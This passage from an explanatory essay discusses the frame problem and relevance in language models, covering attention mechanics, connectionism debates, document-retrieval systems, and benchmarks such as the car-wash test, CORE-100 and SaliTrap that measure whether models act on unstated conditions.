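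Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row for each token, and d is the number of entries in a query. The product $QK^T$ compares every query with every key by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the vectors are long. Softmax then turns a row of scores $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

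$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a model has to continue this text about the tea-cup robot: "The spoon is in the cup. The robot carries the cup to the table. The spoon is now on the". To keep the arithmetic short, we can use invented vectors with four entries and consider only three of the earlier words. The model is processing the last word, whose query is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Earlier word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | $e^{s}$ | Weight |
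|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| cup | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| in | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The weights are the numbers in the fifth column divided by their total, 11.11. If the value for "table" is (10, 0), the value for "cup" is (0, 10) and the value for "in" is (0, 0), the result is

$$0.67\,(10, 0) + 0.24\,(0, 10) + 0.09\,(0, 0) = (6.7,\ 2.4)$$

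Most of this comes from "table", which makes "table" a likely next word. A real model runs many such operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer. According to Millière and Buckner, heads can specialize in different relationships, such as that between a verb and its subject.

Several layers together can also make connections that a single comparison would miss. In an early layer, the vector for the second "spoon" might gain the information that the spoon is in the cup, while the vector for "table" gains the information that the cup went there. In a later layer, these two vectors can match. This process uses no frame axiom or rule about the contents of cups. If the model's output correctly places the spoon on the table, it does so because training adjusted the matrices until the model predicted texts like this one correctly.

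### The cost of comparing everything

With full attention, a chatbot can draw on every earlier token as it processes the current one, so a remark about the spoon can affect the answer 50,000 tokens later. Older recurrent networks read text one word at a time and kept a single running summary of what came before, so a detail from far back could easily fade. *Noosemia* (2025), a paper about why people attribute intentions to AI systems, stresses that attention lets any two positions in the context window interact directly, however far apart.

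The drawback is the amount of computation. If each of $n$ tokens has to be compared with itself and everything before it, the number of comparisons in each head is

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

The number of comparisons is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and about 5 billion for 100,000, so a text a hundred times as long needs ten thousand times as many. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) attributes transformers' maximum input length to this quadratic growth in computation and memory.

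The model therefore has to score every token in its window, even the word "in", before it can ignore any of them. R2D1 similarly examined every implication before ignoring it, but attention differs in two ways. First, R2D1 had to derive each implication, whereas attention only compares vectors that are already there, and can do so in parallel. Second, attention doesn't have to test every group of facts that might matter together, such as the football score, the friend's team and his drinking habits. It only compares pairs, but since each vector may already carry information from other tokens, combinations can build up from layer to layer.

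Fodor said that going through everything was the only guaranteed way for a classical computer to work out a global property. Full attention comes close to doing this for text in the context window, so "sidestepping" seems the wrong word. Modern chips make full attention practical up to a point. Some developers reduce computation by letting certain layers compare only nearby or preselected tokens, but then something has to determine which distant tokens are worth including.

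### Knowledge that nobody can look up

Most of the information available to a model is in its weights, not its context window. Someone who asks for help with a midnight snack might mention that the turkey is poisoned, but won't mention that friction keeps bread on a plate. The fact about the turkey is then in the text, where attention can compare it with everything that follows. Whatever the model has learned about friction is spread across billions of weights that also encode everything else it learned.

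The model can consult the record in its context window again for each new token, but its weights contain no record of friction to consult. The weights determine how the network transforms one vector into another, and for the network, knowing about friction consists in producing sensible text when friction matters. Shea's *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* likewise describes a basic deep network as having a large set of trained dispositions to give certain outputs for certain inputs.

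The stores also change in different ways. Telling a chatbot about the turkey immediately changes the window but not the weights. The model doesn't have to revise any stored belief that turkey is good to eat. Its general disposition to recommend turkey remains, and the new sentence has to outweigh it each time. Similarly, the sentence saying that the spoon was put in the cup stays in the window, and the model has to work out from later sentences where the spoon is now. This removes the bookkeeping that troubled the tea-cup robot, but the model has to repeat the work whenever the question comes up.

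A model also can't search its weights to check whether it has left something out. It might correctly answer a question about whether margarine can contain palm oil, yet not mention palm oil when someone asks what to have for breakfast. In that case the knowledge is there, but the breakfast question doesn't elicit it. R1 similarly had the fact about the bomb but never used it.

### The argument for sidestepping

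The argument that language models avoid the relevance problem altogether goes roughly like this:

1. The relevance problem arises for a system that stores its knowledge as separate sentences and has to find the ones that matter.
2. A language model does not store its knowledge in this way.
3. Training has already shaped the model so that the things that mattered in past text affect what it does now. It paid the cost of finding out what is relevant in advance.
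4. So when a request arrives, the model has no sentences to search and no stream of deductions to cut short.

R1D1 could go on deducing consequences indefinitely. A language model does a fixed amount of work for each token, given the length of the text so far. It can't get stuck deducing facts about the wagon's wheels before producing any answer, though the answer it produces may be bad.

This is less clear for models that write out their reasoning. Such a model could spend thousands of tokens on the wheels, so Fodor's question about when to stop thinking applies to it again. It has no separate rule for deciding that it has thought enough. Training shapes both what the model writes and when it stops, although developers can also impose a limit.

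A supporter of the argument can accept most of what Fodor said, including that any belief may bear on any other and that relevance is not a local property of a symbol. But they reject, for language models, his premise that the machine responds only to the local, formal properties of its symbols. In a transformer, the vector for "wind" starts out the same in a plan to sail to Chicago as in a plan to drive there, but after a few layers the two vectors differ. Grindrod makes a related point about language, that transformers combine a fixed starting meaning for each word with a meaning that depends on context. Fodor thought the fixed form of a symbol made such effects impossible to explain, but a transformer has both a fixed starting point for each word and sensitivity to context.

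The first step of the argument is the most doubtful. Dennett's original question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, was how "a cognitive creature … with many beliefs about the world" keeps them roughly accurate when it acts. He didn't say that the beliefs had to be sentences. If a model has beliefs in any useful sense, or even just a lot of information, we can still ask how the right part of it affects the answer. The argument shows that an endless search through a list can't happen inside the network, but whether the right information affects the answer depends on how well the model was trained.

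### An older dispute about neural networks

Philosophers had this argument about connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks, before language models existed. Haselager (1997), in *Cognitive science and folk psychology*, examined the frame problem for both classical AI and connectionism. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, addressed the claim that connectionism could easily solve the problem while classical cognitive science never could.

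Haselager and Van Rappard considered the idea of an intrinsic representation, one whose own structure guarantees that the right consequences follow. In a scale model of a kitchen, for example, lifting the toy cup also lifts the toy spoon inside it, without anyone having to write a rule about spoons. Neural networks seemed promising because they represent things by patterns of activity spread over many units, which might have the same advantage. Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that such patterns could hold large amounts of complexly structured information, or that the small networks of the time would scale up. They concluded that the frame problem was "no less serious" for connectionism than for the classical approach.

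The doubt about scale now looks mistaken. Networks of the same general kind now write long computer programs and, as Millière and Buckner report, match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science and advanced mathematics. They probably couldn't do this without encoding a lot of structured information. But this doesn't show that the frame problem has gone away, because most of the relevance problems that Samuels distinguished in 2010, and Chow after him, don't depend on how a system stores its knowledge.

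Samuels suggests in *Classical Computational Models* that some neural networks may describe how a brain or computer carries out classical processes at a lower level. This complicates any argument that relies on the difference between networks and classical machines. A trained network could have something that works like a list of sentences even if no such list is visible. Parallel processing isn't an advantage unique to networks either, since a classical system can also apply many rules at once. Researchers have to examine a trained language model to find out which kind of processing it uses on a given task.

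### Whether attention tracks relevance

An attention weight is not a reliable measure of relevance, although Millière and Buckner say that the weights reflect "contextual relevance". A head that links verbs to their subjects will give the subject a high weight whether or not it matters to what the user wants. The weights also depend only on the differences between scores, because they are calculated with softmax. In the example about the spoon, the scores 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and scores of −8, −9 and −10 would give the same weights. The weights must add up to 1 even if none of the tokens is useful.

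Miracchi argues in *Updating the Frame Problem* that, to make progress on the problem, AI theorists should think of an agent's use of information as something inherently mental, of the kind we find in genuinely intelligent action. On such a view, one would have to show that the system used the information for a purpose, not just that information flowed from "table" to the next word. This standard is demanding, and someone who only wants a warning about the turkey can do without it, as long as the information has the right effect on the answer.

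The best reply to the objection is that relevance to a goal may depend on many parts of the network working together, so we shouldn't expect to find it in a single attention weight. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, looked for those parts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, a search query and asked either whether a document answered it or which of two documents was more relevant. They used 100 queries from each of two collections. Each query came with one document that people had marked as relevant and another that was treated as irrelevant but had ranked highly in a keyword search. Because the second document shared words with the query, matching words would often not have been enough to tell the two apart.

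Their method, activation patching, takes three runs. The model first processes the relevant document, and the researchers save the activity of one component. The model then processes the irrelevant document. Finally it processes the irrelevant document again, but with the saved activity copied into that one component. Let $D$ be the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no". The component's effect is

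$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

If D is 4 for the relevant document, −2 for the irrelevant one and 1 after the patch, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5. Copying this component alone moves the answer halfway from "no" to "yes".

Liu and colleagues found that early layers extract information from the query and the document, middle layers combine it with the instruction, and a few attention heads in later layers produce the answer in the required form. Both versions of the task relied on the same components. When the researchers disabled these, the model could no longer judge relevance or rank documents effectively. This is evidence that the components help cause the model's performance, which attention weights alone would not provide.

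The experiment also counts against the claim that the question of relevance never arises for these models. At least when someone asks, parts of the network work together to answer it. The experiment doesn't show whether the same parts do anything when nobody asks, because the researchers supplied the query, the document and the instruction to compare them. R1 might have done well on a test like that, since it had all the information it needed to see that the bomb mattered. It failed because nothing prompted it to consider whether the bomb mattered.

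### Solving problems in advance

Dennett complained that scripts only solve a program's frame problems in advance, for the situations that the designer expects. One could say the same of training, because the people who wrote the training text had already judged what was relevant. A recipe mentions the oven temperature but not the color of the kitchen walls, and an accident report describes the loose bolt that mattered. A network that learns to continue such texts learns from billions of these judgments what people tend to mention.

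At its simplest, the suspicion is that a model looks up its answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by finding each remark in a giant database and giving the reply stored with it. A language model can't be doing only that. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are

$$10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80}$$

possible sequences of 20 words, and even the small fraction that make sense would be far too many to store. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorize some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they demonstrably produce text that was not in their training data.

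A subtler version allows that models produce new text but holds that they do well only on cases close to those they trained on. Statisticians call this interpolation, as opposed to extrapolation into regions with little or no data. Millière and Buckner see some merit in this, because small changes in how a task is worded can make a model's performance collapse. But they also cite an experiment that trained models only on text in which each verb stood right next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away, so they had learned something more general than the examples required. Grammar is much more regular than everyday life, though, so this is only weak evidence that models can handle problems like the bomb on the wagon.

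Nunes and Antunes (2024) take the objection furthest in *Machines of Meaning*. They argue that language models face a modern version of the frame problem, one of prediction, because they are confined to the data and symbols they were trained on. In their view, a machine needs to learn what its symbols mean by using them in the world, where its own goals determine what is relevant. This would explain why a model might fail in a situation that nobody has written about. It doesn't imply that the model will fail in every new situation, since most new situations combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways.

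People also rely on solutions worked out in advance, as when climbers remind one another to check what cooking fuel will be available. Dennett also complained that a program with scripts learned nothing when the world departed from them. Language models do better here, because they acquired their stereotypes from experience, if only other people's, and can adapt to what is in the context window. Google's PaLM, for instance, explained a joke when its prompt included two other jokes with explanations. But this learning lasts only while the text stays in the window. A cook who once nearly served poisoned turkey will be more careful for years, while a deployed model needs a note about the incident or more training to retain the lesson.

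The comparison with scripts accurately describes where the model's sense of relevance comes from, but understates how far it extends. The training text also includes discussions of the frame problem itself, which affects what we can learn by questioning models. When *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) put the problem to 13 models in a written prompt, a good answer could have drawn partly on what philosophers had written about it.

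### Long histories

Shea's if-then problem is that a system would need a separate disposition for every long chain of inputs. This is a serious problem for a network that retains the past only as a change in its state. In the fruit tree example, the change made in the evening has to survive everything that happens before the choice of path the next morning.

A transformer seems to be in a better position. If a written log of the evening and the morning fits in the context window, the sentence about the tree is still there word for word, and a question about the path can match it directly. The network needs one disposition that works across many different logs, rather than a separate one for each thing that might have happened overnight. In this respect the window is more like the explicit memory that Shea recommends as the remedy.

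The remedy is incomplete because, after finding the sentence, the model must still respond to it correctly, and that response comes from the weights. Shea holds that human-like intelligence needs both dispositions about particular subjects and reasoning that works the same way whatever its subject. A network that merely treats its memories as extra input to trained dispositions is limited to what those dispositions cover. Written reasoning might supply some of this general reasoning, because a model can write down an intermediate conclusion and then work from it. How much it supplies is an empirical question, and the answer has probably changed since Shea's examples, which included GPT-4's trouble keeping a novel coherent.

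### Agents that have to choose what to read

A company's records or the documents in a lawsuit may be far too long for a model's context window, so developers give models tools for searching files and opening some of them. Many systems turn the question and each stored passage into vectors and retrieve the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Either way, the system has to pick from a list of stored items. The argument that language models sidestep the frame problem doesn't cover this, because it was about a network with nothing to search.

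Retrieving whatever is most similar also runs into Machery's objection that similarity is not relevance. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. The task is to work out whom Dracula killed on his way to England and after he arrived. One cutting describes an unidentified corpse tied to the helm of a ship, but doesn't mention Dracula. The captain wrote in his log that he meant to tie his hands to the wheel, so the corpse is his. The crew had seen a tall, thin stranger on board, and a diarist elsewhere in the book describes Dracula the same way. A reader has to know about the log to see that the cutting is relevant, and about the stranger to see that the log is.

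Theologitis and colleagues tried nine existing systems, and all missed these deaths. One linked the names and facts in the documents into a network, but the crew never identify Dracula, so no link led from him to the dead sailors. Another took notes as it read the documents, but it dropped the deaths from its notes before it reached the passage that explained them.

Their own system, R3Con, borrows from the theory of relevance realization that Vervaeke helped develop. A model summarizes what each document contributes to the question. It then rereads each document alongside the summaries of all the others, but without its earlier summary of that document, which might mislead it. Next it designs a suitable structure, such as a table of deaths with causes and evidence, and fills it in from the documents. Finally, an agent that can write code answers the question using the summaries and the table.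 R3Con found all 13 victims. On two sets of questions about large document collections, it beat the best of the other systems by 20 and 8.4 percentage points. Using a small open model, it also did better than Anthropic's coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, at a little over a quarter of the cost.

These results are in tension with the claim by Jaeger and colleagues, Vervaeke among them, that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization. They don't refute it, since finding Dracula's victims is a small-world task by Jaeger's standards, with a fixed question and a fixed set of documents. But a program was able to use one part of the theory, the idea that relevance changes as understanding grows.

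R3Con gets its results by reading every document. With 300 documents, two rounds of summaries and one pass to fill in the table take 900 readings. That is practical for an existing collection, but not for the whole internet. An agent with open-ended access has to leave most documents unread and choose which to open based on titles, search results and whatever its training disposes it to try. If it never opens the newspaper, the corpse isn't in its context window, so attention can't connect the corpse with the captain.

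## Tests of whether models act on what matters

Language models can overlook a decisive fact even when they have nothing to search through. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

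The car has to be there. This is an unstated condition, a fact that nobody mentions but that decides which action can achieve the goal. The need for oars in McCarthy's river puzzle was another. Recognizing that the car has to be there takes no special knowledge, so the question tests whether a model uses what it knows without being told to.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that provides access to them. On a single run, 42 said walk. Over ten runs each, five models said drive every time and 33 never did. Models that said walk usually explained that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel, which is true but irrelevant.

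People make this mistake too. A survey company gave 10,000 people the same question and the same two answers, and 71.5% chose to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better than that over their ten runs.

### Stating the task first

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, looked for what would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer correctly. Jo set the distance at 100 meters and ran each version of the prompt 20 times.

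| Added to the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| The role, and facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| The role, and an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| The role, the facts and the instruction | 19 of 20 (95%) |

The added facts included that the user's Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. The model still failed in 14 of 20 runs, even with the car's location in its context window. Instructing it to state the task worked much better, though the instruction added no facts about the car.

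Jo's explanation is that the model has to write down the task before it chooses an action. In all 17 successful runs, the task it wrote down was about getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it was about getting the person there. Once the model has written that the car needs to be there, it takes this into account in the text that follows. However, a model that writes "get the car to the car wash" has already picked out what matters, so the sentence may be a sign of success rather than its cause.

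The model had the knowledge it needed. When it answered the bare question wrongly, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself 19 times out of 20. The follow-up question nearly reveals the answer, but it adds no new facts. Dennett's robot R1 similarly knew that the bomb was on the wagon, but didn't realize that pulling the wagon out of the room would bring the bomb too.

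The experiment tested one model on one question. The right answer was always to drive, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every trip would have scored 20 out of 20.

### Why "drive" alone proves little

A model can say "drive" for bad reasons. In Wunderlich's test, the model Sonar Pro sometimes justified this answer by saying that walking burns calories and producing food uses energy. A model may also have read about the test. On another Opper page, one model defended driving partly by noting that top models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass. Or a model may have learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions.

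To separate these cases, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, pair each question with one in which the condition no longer applies. Suppose the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car can then stay at home, and for a short trip the sensible answer is to walk. A model can respond to the two questions in four ways:

| Washing the car | Buying a gift card | What the model is doing |
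|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | Responding to the condition |
| Drive | Drive | Applying the condition even when it is absent |
| Walk | Walk | Missing the condition |
| Walk | Drive | Getting both wrong |

An ordinary test asks only about washing the car, so it gives full marks for both of the top two rows. Li and colleagues instead measure selectivity, which is how much more often a model chooses the action a condition requires when the condition holds than when it does not:

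$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability of that action when the condition applies, and $p_R$ is its probability after an edit removes the condition. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always drives scores 0 (1 − 1), as does one that always walks (0 − 0).

Take GPT-5.4 on the benchmark described below. It chose the action that the condition required in 91.6% of trials when the condition applied, which looks like a good result. But it also chose that action in 30.6% of trials when the condition was absent. Its selectivity is therefore 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.61. Its average accuracy over the two kinds of question is

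$$\frac{0.916 + (1 - 0.306)}{2} = 0.805$$

which is 11 points lower than the ordinary test would report. The ordinary test flatters any model that applies absent conditions more often than it misses real ones.

Selectivity measures whether a system responds to changed facts, which is one of the tests implied by Dennett's examples. A model also can't easily score well by memorizing a famous question, because one that has only learned to say "drive" whenever a car wash is mentioned will get the gift card question wrong.

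### A condition that shifts the odds

Li and colleagues also looked at how the condition and the distance combine. They took seven models whose weights are public and read off the probability that each would answer "walk" or "drive", without letting it write anything first. They expressed the preference as

$$s = \ln \frac{P(\text{walk})}{P(\text{drive})}$$

so that a positive score favors walking, a negative one favors driving, and zero means the two are equally likely. They then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, both for getting a car washed and for getting a coffee.

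The answer should depend on distance for a trip to get coffee, but not for a trip to the car wash, because the car has to be there whether the trip is 10 meters or 10 kilometers. If this requirement determined a model's answer, its car wash scores would form a flat line below zero across all distances.

None of the seven models did this. In each of them, the preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as the preference for walking to the coffee shop (the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.97). The condition lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. Three of the models show how this works:

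| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m away | Score for car wash, 10 m away | Shortest tested distance at which it drives for coffee | Shortest tested distance at which it drives to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 meters, the condition lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 3.5, which divides the odds of walking by about 33. But the model favored walking such a short distance so strongly that the odds were still about 134 to 1 in favor of leaving the car behind.

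GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to recommend driving for every wording of the car-wash question. Yet at 10 meters, the condition shifted its score by only 3.0, less than it shifted Qwen3-32B's. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer because its initial preference for walking was slight, even for a coffee 10 meters away. Had it started at Qwen3-32B's score of 8.4, the same shift would have left it at 5.4, still strongly favoring walking.

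This is what we might expect of a system whose sense of relevance consists of trained dispositions. Most texts about short trips favor walking, and such a system would weigh the need for the car as one more consideration, whereas a person who noticed that need would treat it as decisive.

The result is limited, though, because the models couldn't write out their reasoning and are smaller than the best commercial ones. A shift can also be large enough to give the right answer every time. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheap shop that didn't offer the service the user needed, five of six models chose correctly at every price. A model's answer also depends a good deal on how the question is asked. In Wunderlich's test, where models also had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" in only one run out of ten.

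### A hundred matched pairs

To find out how common such mistakes are, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, and ran 14 models on it. In most prompts, something obvious, such as a short distance, a low price or a quick method, suggests one action, but an unstated condition may rule it out. The condition might be that an object has to be at the destination, nobody can carry a sofa home on foot, a car can't be driven on a flat tire, a gas station doesn't repair tires, or the shop is closed.

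When a condition applied, the models chose correctly 84.2% of the time on average. They were least accurate, at 61.5%, when an object had to be present, as at the car wash. Accuracy also fell as the obvious but misleading cue got stronger. On 19 scenarios tested at three cue strengths, it was 70.0% with a strong cue (the car wash is 50 meters from the front door), 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one (two miles away).

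HOB could not measure selectivity well enough because its versions without the condition differed from the originals in too many other ways. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, 100 scenarios in which a small edit removes the condition and leaves the rest unchanged. In one, replacing "couch" with "lamp" is enough, because a lamp, unlike a couch, is light enough to carry.

Five people judged each version of each scenario. A scenario was eligible only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action, and if removing the condition reversed their choice. The benchmark includes 100 of the 141 candidates. Ten models then answered every question seven times, choosing between two labeled options.

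| Model | Chose the required action when the condition applied | Chose the same action when it did not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
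| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models acted on absent conditions more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case. It never missed a condition, so an ordinary test would rank it first. But it ranks fourth on selectivity, because in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually kept choosing the same action after the reason for that action was removed.

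DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than the human raters, but the margin is too small to mean much. The human score is also inflated, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because they used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep. People who had never seen the scenarios, or who answered in a hurry like Wunderlich's 10,000, would probably score lower. On this evidence, the best models are about as good as people at using an unstated condition when it matters and ignoring it when it doesn't, at least in short everyday questions with two possible answers.

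The models still missed conditions mostly when an object had to be present. In those 16 scenarios, they chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem is true of only some of them. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of trials on these scenarios and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time. These figures are from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

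Dreyfus's account of skill offers one possible reason why presence is the hard case, since people rarely write that you need to bring your car to the car wash. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would have to explain why models do much better on other things people rarely spell out, such as not carrying a couch home.

Models applied conditions that were absent between 19% and 28% of the time, at about the same rate for every kind of condition. Selectivity weights this error as heavily as missing a real condition, though the two are rarely equally harmful. Driving 50 meters to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty. A cautious habit of assuming that a condition holds can therefore be reasonable. It becomes a problem when the cautious action does more harm, or when we take the habit as evidence that the model has understood the situation.

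### Fixes and graders that see the condition everywhere

Jo's experiment suggested that a better prompt could fix the failure. Li and colleagues tested three such prompts on four models. One told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal down into steps or resources. The third is close to Jo's instruction to state the task.

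Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity. Breaking down the goal raised the score of DeepSeek R1, which was already among the best models, by 0.04. Half of the 12 estimates were negative.

For GPT-5.4, for example, listing the necessary conditions raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point when a condition applied, but made the model 4.9 points more likely to apply a condition that wasn't there, so its selectivity fell. A fourth prompt, which told models to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable, had a much worse effect on DeepSeek R1. The model became 31 points more likely to apply absent conditions, and its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy when the condition applied hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have detected the harm.

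This is partly because there was little left to fix. Claude Opus 4.6 already scored 100% when conditions applied, and a prompt that tells a model to look for conditions is unlikely to help it ignore them. But GPT-OSS-120B scored only 87%, and both listing conditions and breaking down the goal made it slightly worse. Li and colleagues didn't try their prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Jo's instruction might still have made that model more selective. To find out, Jo would have needed to ask about the gift card as well.

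Models that grade other models' answers can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. It graded all of them correctly when given only the question, the right answer and the response. When they also told it which condition the scenario was designed to test, it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers in cases where that condition had been removed. For example, after being told that a drive-through requires a vehicle, it applied that requirement where it was irrelevant.

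### Whether the information is there but unused

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, three of the same researchers (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) looked inside two open models for the source of the failure. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether the condition applied. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B.

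Like Liu, Mao and Wen, they then used activation patching. They copied the model's activity at the last token in one layer from a prompt that stated the condition outright into one that didn't. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect, even though the probe could read the condition from that layer. They conclude that the models represent the condition but don't always use it in the decision.

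The evidence for this is only suggestive. The prompts with and without the condition contain different words, so the probe may have detected those words rather than any grasp of what they imply. A patch may have had no effect because it was applied to the wrong place in the network. The same paper also reports that prompts such as those asking the model to list conditions did enormous harm when no condition applied, far more than Li, Zhang and colleagues found with more carefully matched pairs, so its results need repeating.

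### Plans that cannot work

One of the two options in the car-wash question is right, but *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied requests for which no plan will work. Each of the 1,145 items in its benchmark, SaliTrap, surrounds an impossible task with numbers that may prompt a model to calculate an answer.

In one item, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand across a building site, carrying it in a funnel that must stay open at the bottom. Each load can weigh up to 8 kilograms, and the user asks how many trips it will take. A model that accepts the setup will answer 38, when it should point out that the sand will run out of the funnel. Other items involve paying at a supermarket with amusement-park tokens, navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field, and studying next week to improve last week's exam result.

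Wu and colleagues tested 12 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to make a plan in 54.8% of items. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight of the models did so in fewer than 30%.

These figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected the items for being hard. They tested each draft on strong models. If a model spotted the hidden problem, another model rewrote the draft to hide it better, and only drafts that had fooled a model went into the benchmark. The models used for this included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so their low scores are partly due to the selection. Wu and colleagues say the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses rather than to estimate how common they are. They also didn't test people, some of whom might make the same mistakes, such as starting to divide 300 by 8.

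Models often mentioned the problem and made the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of items, more often than it refused. So failing to act on a relevant fact doesn't always mean that the fact never came up. This differs from R1's failure, since R1 never thought about the bomb before pulling the wagon out.

Wu and colleagues retested four of the models on such cases. They removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the impossible thing was possible. The models now gave the right verdict in 90% to 97% of cases. This supports the view that the original request had kept them from acting on what they knew. But the researchers only retested items where the model had already noticed the problem, so the high scores are unsurprising. They didn't check the items where the model had raised no objection, where a real gap in knowledge would show up.

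Prompts seemed to help a great deal. When Wu and colleagues told the models to check first whether the tools and materials could do the job, GLM-5.1's score rose from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. However, every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that rejected every request would score 100%. Without a matching set of possible tasks, such as moving the sand in a bucket, we can't tell whether the prompts made the models better at recognizing impossible tasks or just more likely to reject any task.

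### Ignoring what does not matter

A sense of relevance also involves leaving things out, which R2D1 struggled to do. Researchers have tested this in models by adding irrelevant text to problems. In the best-known early study, Shi and colleagues (2023) found that a single irrelevant sentence could substantially lower a model's accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) and Yang and colleagues (2025) published further tests of this kind. Wang and Sun (2025) reported that models became steadily worse at retrieving information as competing information accumulated, and that telling them to focus helped only a little.

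More recent models seem to cope well with small distractions. For each CORE-100 scenario, Li and colleagues also wrote a version with an irrelevant clause, for example that the couch has a light gray fabric cover. The added clause lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points in any of the ten models, and by about one point or less in most. More distraction may still matter. In SaliTrap, which averages six distracting numbers per item, models did worse on items with more numbers. But Wu and colleagues did not add numbers to otherwise identical questions, so those items may have differed in other ways too.

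Shoko Oka's *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* includes a small benchmark designed to test the frame problem itself. Oka gave 13 models a list of ten things going on in a city, such as mimosa in bloom, an apartment building about to collapse and delays at the station. The models had to say which of these events affected the route to the library, suggest a route, and then revise it when a path was closed and the user also wanted to visit a museum. Over five runs, OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, while several small open models scored 10 or less.

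The results are weak evidence about relevance. There was only one scenario, and the only grader was GPT-4o, which was also one of the models under test. The prompt doesn't include any locations in the city, so no route can be shown to be right. The biggest problem is that the prompt lists the candidate facts and asks the model to sort them, which R2D1 could have done given enough time. The car-wash question is a harder test of relevance because the decisive fact isn't listed in the prompt.

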